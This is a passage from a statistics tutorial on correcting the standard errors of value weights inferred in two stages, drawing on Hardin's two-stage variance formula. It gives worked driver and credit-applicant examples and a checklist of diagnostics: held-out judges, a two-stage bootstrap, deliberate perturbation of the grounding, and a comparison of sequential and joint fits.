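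Hardin (2002), in *The robust variance estimator for two-stage models*, writes the corrected variance of the second-stage estimates as

V₂ + V₂(CV₁Cᵀ − RV₁Cᵀ − CV₁Rᵀ)V₂.

V₁ is the variance of the first-stage estimates, and V₂ is the variance the second stage would have if those estimates were exact. C measures how strongly the second-stage fit depends on the first-stage estimates. R measures how strongly chance errors in the two stages are correlated. If different people supply the per-value comparisons and the overall choices, these errors are usually uncorrelated, which makes R zero, so the correction can only increase the variance.

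For the noisy driver, 1,000 observed trips would give the efficiency weight a standard error of about 0.06 if the grounding were exact. When the sustainability lead is estimated from 20 judges, the corrected standard error is about 0.16. Even an unlimited number of trips would only reduce it to about 0.15, so the modeller should look for more judges.

Hardin's example, which uses data on 100 credit card applicants, shows that the correction can change a conclusion. The first stage predicted whether each application would succeed, and the second used that prediction and other variables to explain how many negative credit reports the applicant had. The correction raised the standard error on the predicted chance of success from 3.66 to 10.83. The effect of monthly spending was 3.4 times its standard error before the correction, which most researchers would consider strong evidence, but only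 1.6 times afterward.

The formula assumes that both models are correct. Hardin also describes a "sandwich" estimator, which is more reliable when the amount of random error varies between observations. Neither version changes the estimate, so a modeller who confused efficiency with sustainability could still report a wrong weight with a correctly calculated standard error.

### Finding the fault

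A modeller can use these ideas to find where inferred weights might be going wrong. The checks below start with the grounding because its errors affect every later step.

1. **Test the grounding on new per-value comparisons.** The modeller sets aside some judges entirely, learns the grounding from the others, and checks the predictions for each value and each judge. The test should include close decisions and pairs on which the values conflict. If the grounding fails for everybody, it needs more data or better features. If it fails badly for only a few people, they may mean something different by the value. A stretched score can pass this test perfectly, so the modeller should also ask some direct trade-off questions.

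2. **Resample through both stages.** The modeller draws a new set of judges at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and does the same with each agent's observed choices. She then relearns the grounding and the weights, and repeats the whole process a few hundred times. For comparison, she also resamples only the choices. If the weights vary much more in the full version, as with 0.16 against 0.06 above, the per-value data are the weak point. Resampling cannot reveal a mistake that all the judges share, since every new sample will contain it.

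3. **Change the grounding on purpose and refit.** The modeller halves one score, mixes a fifth of one value into another, or removes a value, and sees how far the weights move. For the driver who counts efficiency double, the conclusion that efficiency matters more to him survives mixing a fifth of it into the sustainability score, but not halving that score. The modeller would then know that the scale needs checking before she reports his priorities.

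4. **Compare sequential and joint weights.** Both learners should get the same data. If their weights agree, the choices don't conflict with the grounding, although both could still be wrong in the same way. If the weights differ, the modeller tests both groundings on the per-value comparisons she set aside.

| Result on new per-value comparisons | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The joint grounding predicts better | Too few judgements in the first stage | Use the joint grounding, or ask more judges |
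| The fixed grounding predicts better | Choices reflect habits, constraints or missing values | Keep the grounding fixed and investigate the choices |
| Both predict equally well | The scale is undetermined, or the choice data fit the model poorly | Ask trade-off questions and check how consistent each agent is |

In the case with 20 judges and no errands, the fixed grounding predicts that 55% of new judges will call the highway more sustainable, and the joint grounding predicts 68%. In the case with 200 judges and errands, the fixed grounding predicts 69% and the joint grounding predicts 57%. The true share is 69% in both cases. A panel of 100 new judges would usually be enough to tell which grounding was closer, because chance typically shifts the share in a panel that size by about 5 percentage points.

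The new judgements must come from people, not from a rule like the one that produced the Swiss comfort labels. They should also cover the options agents choose between. A modeller using SVSL-P could set aside some of the per-value answers it collects during training.
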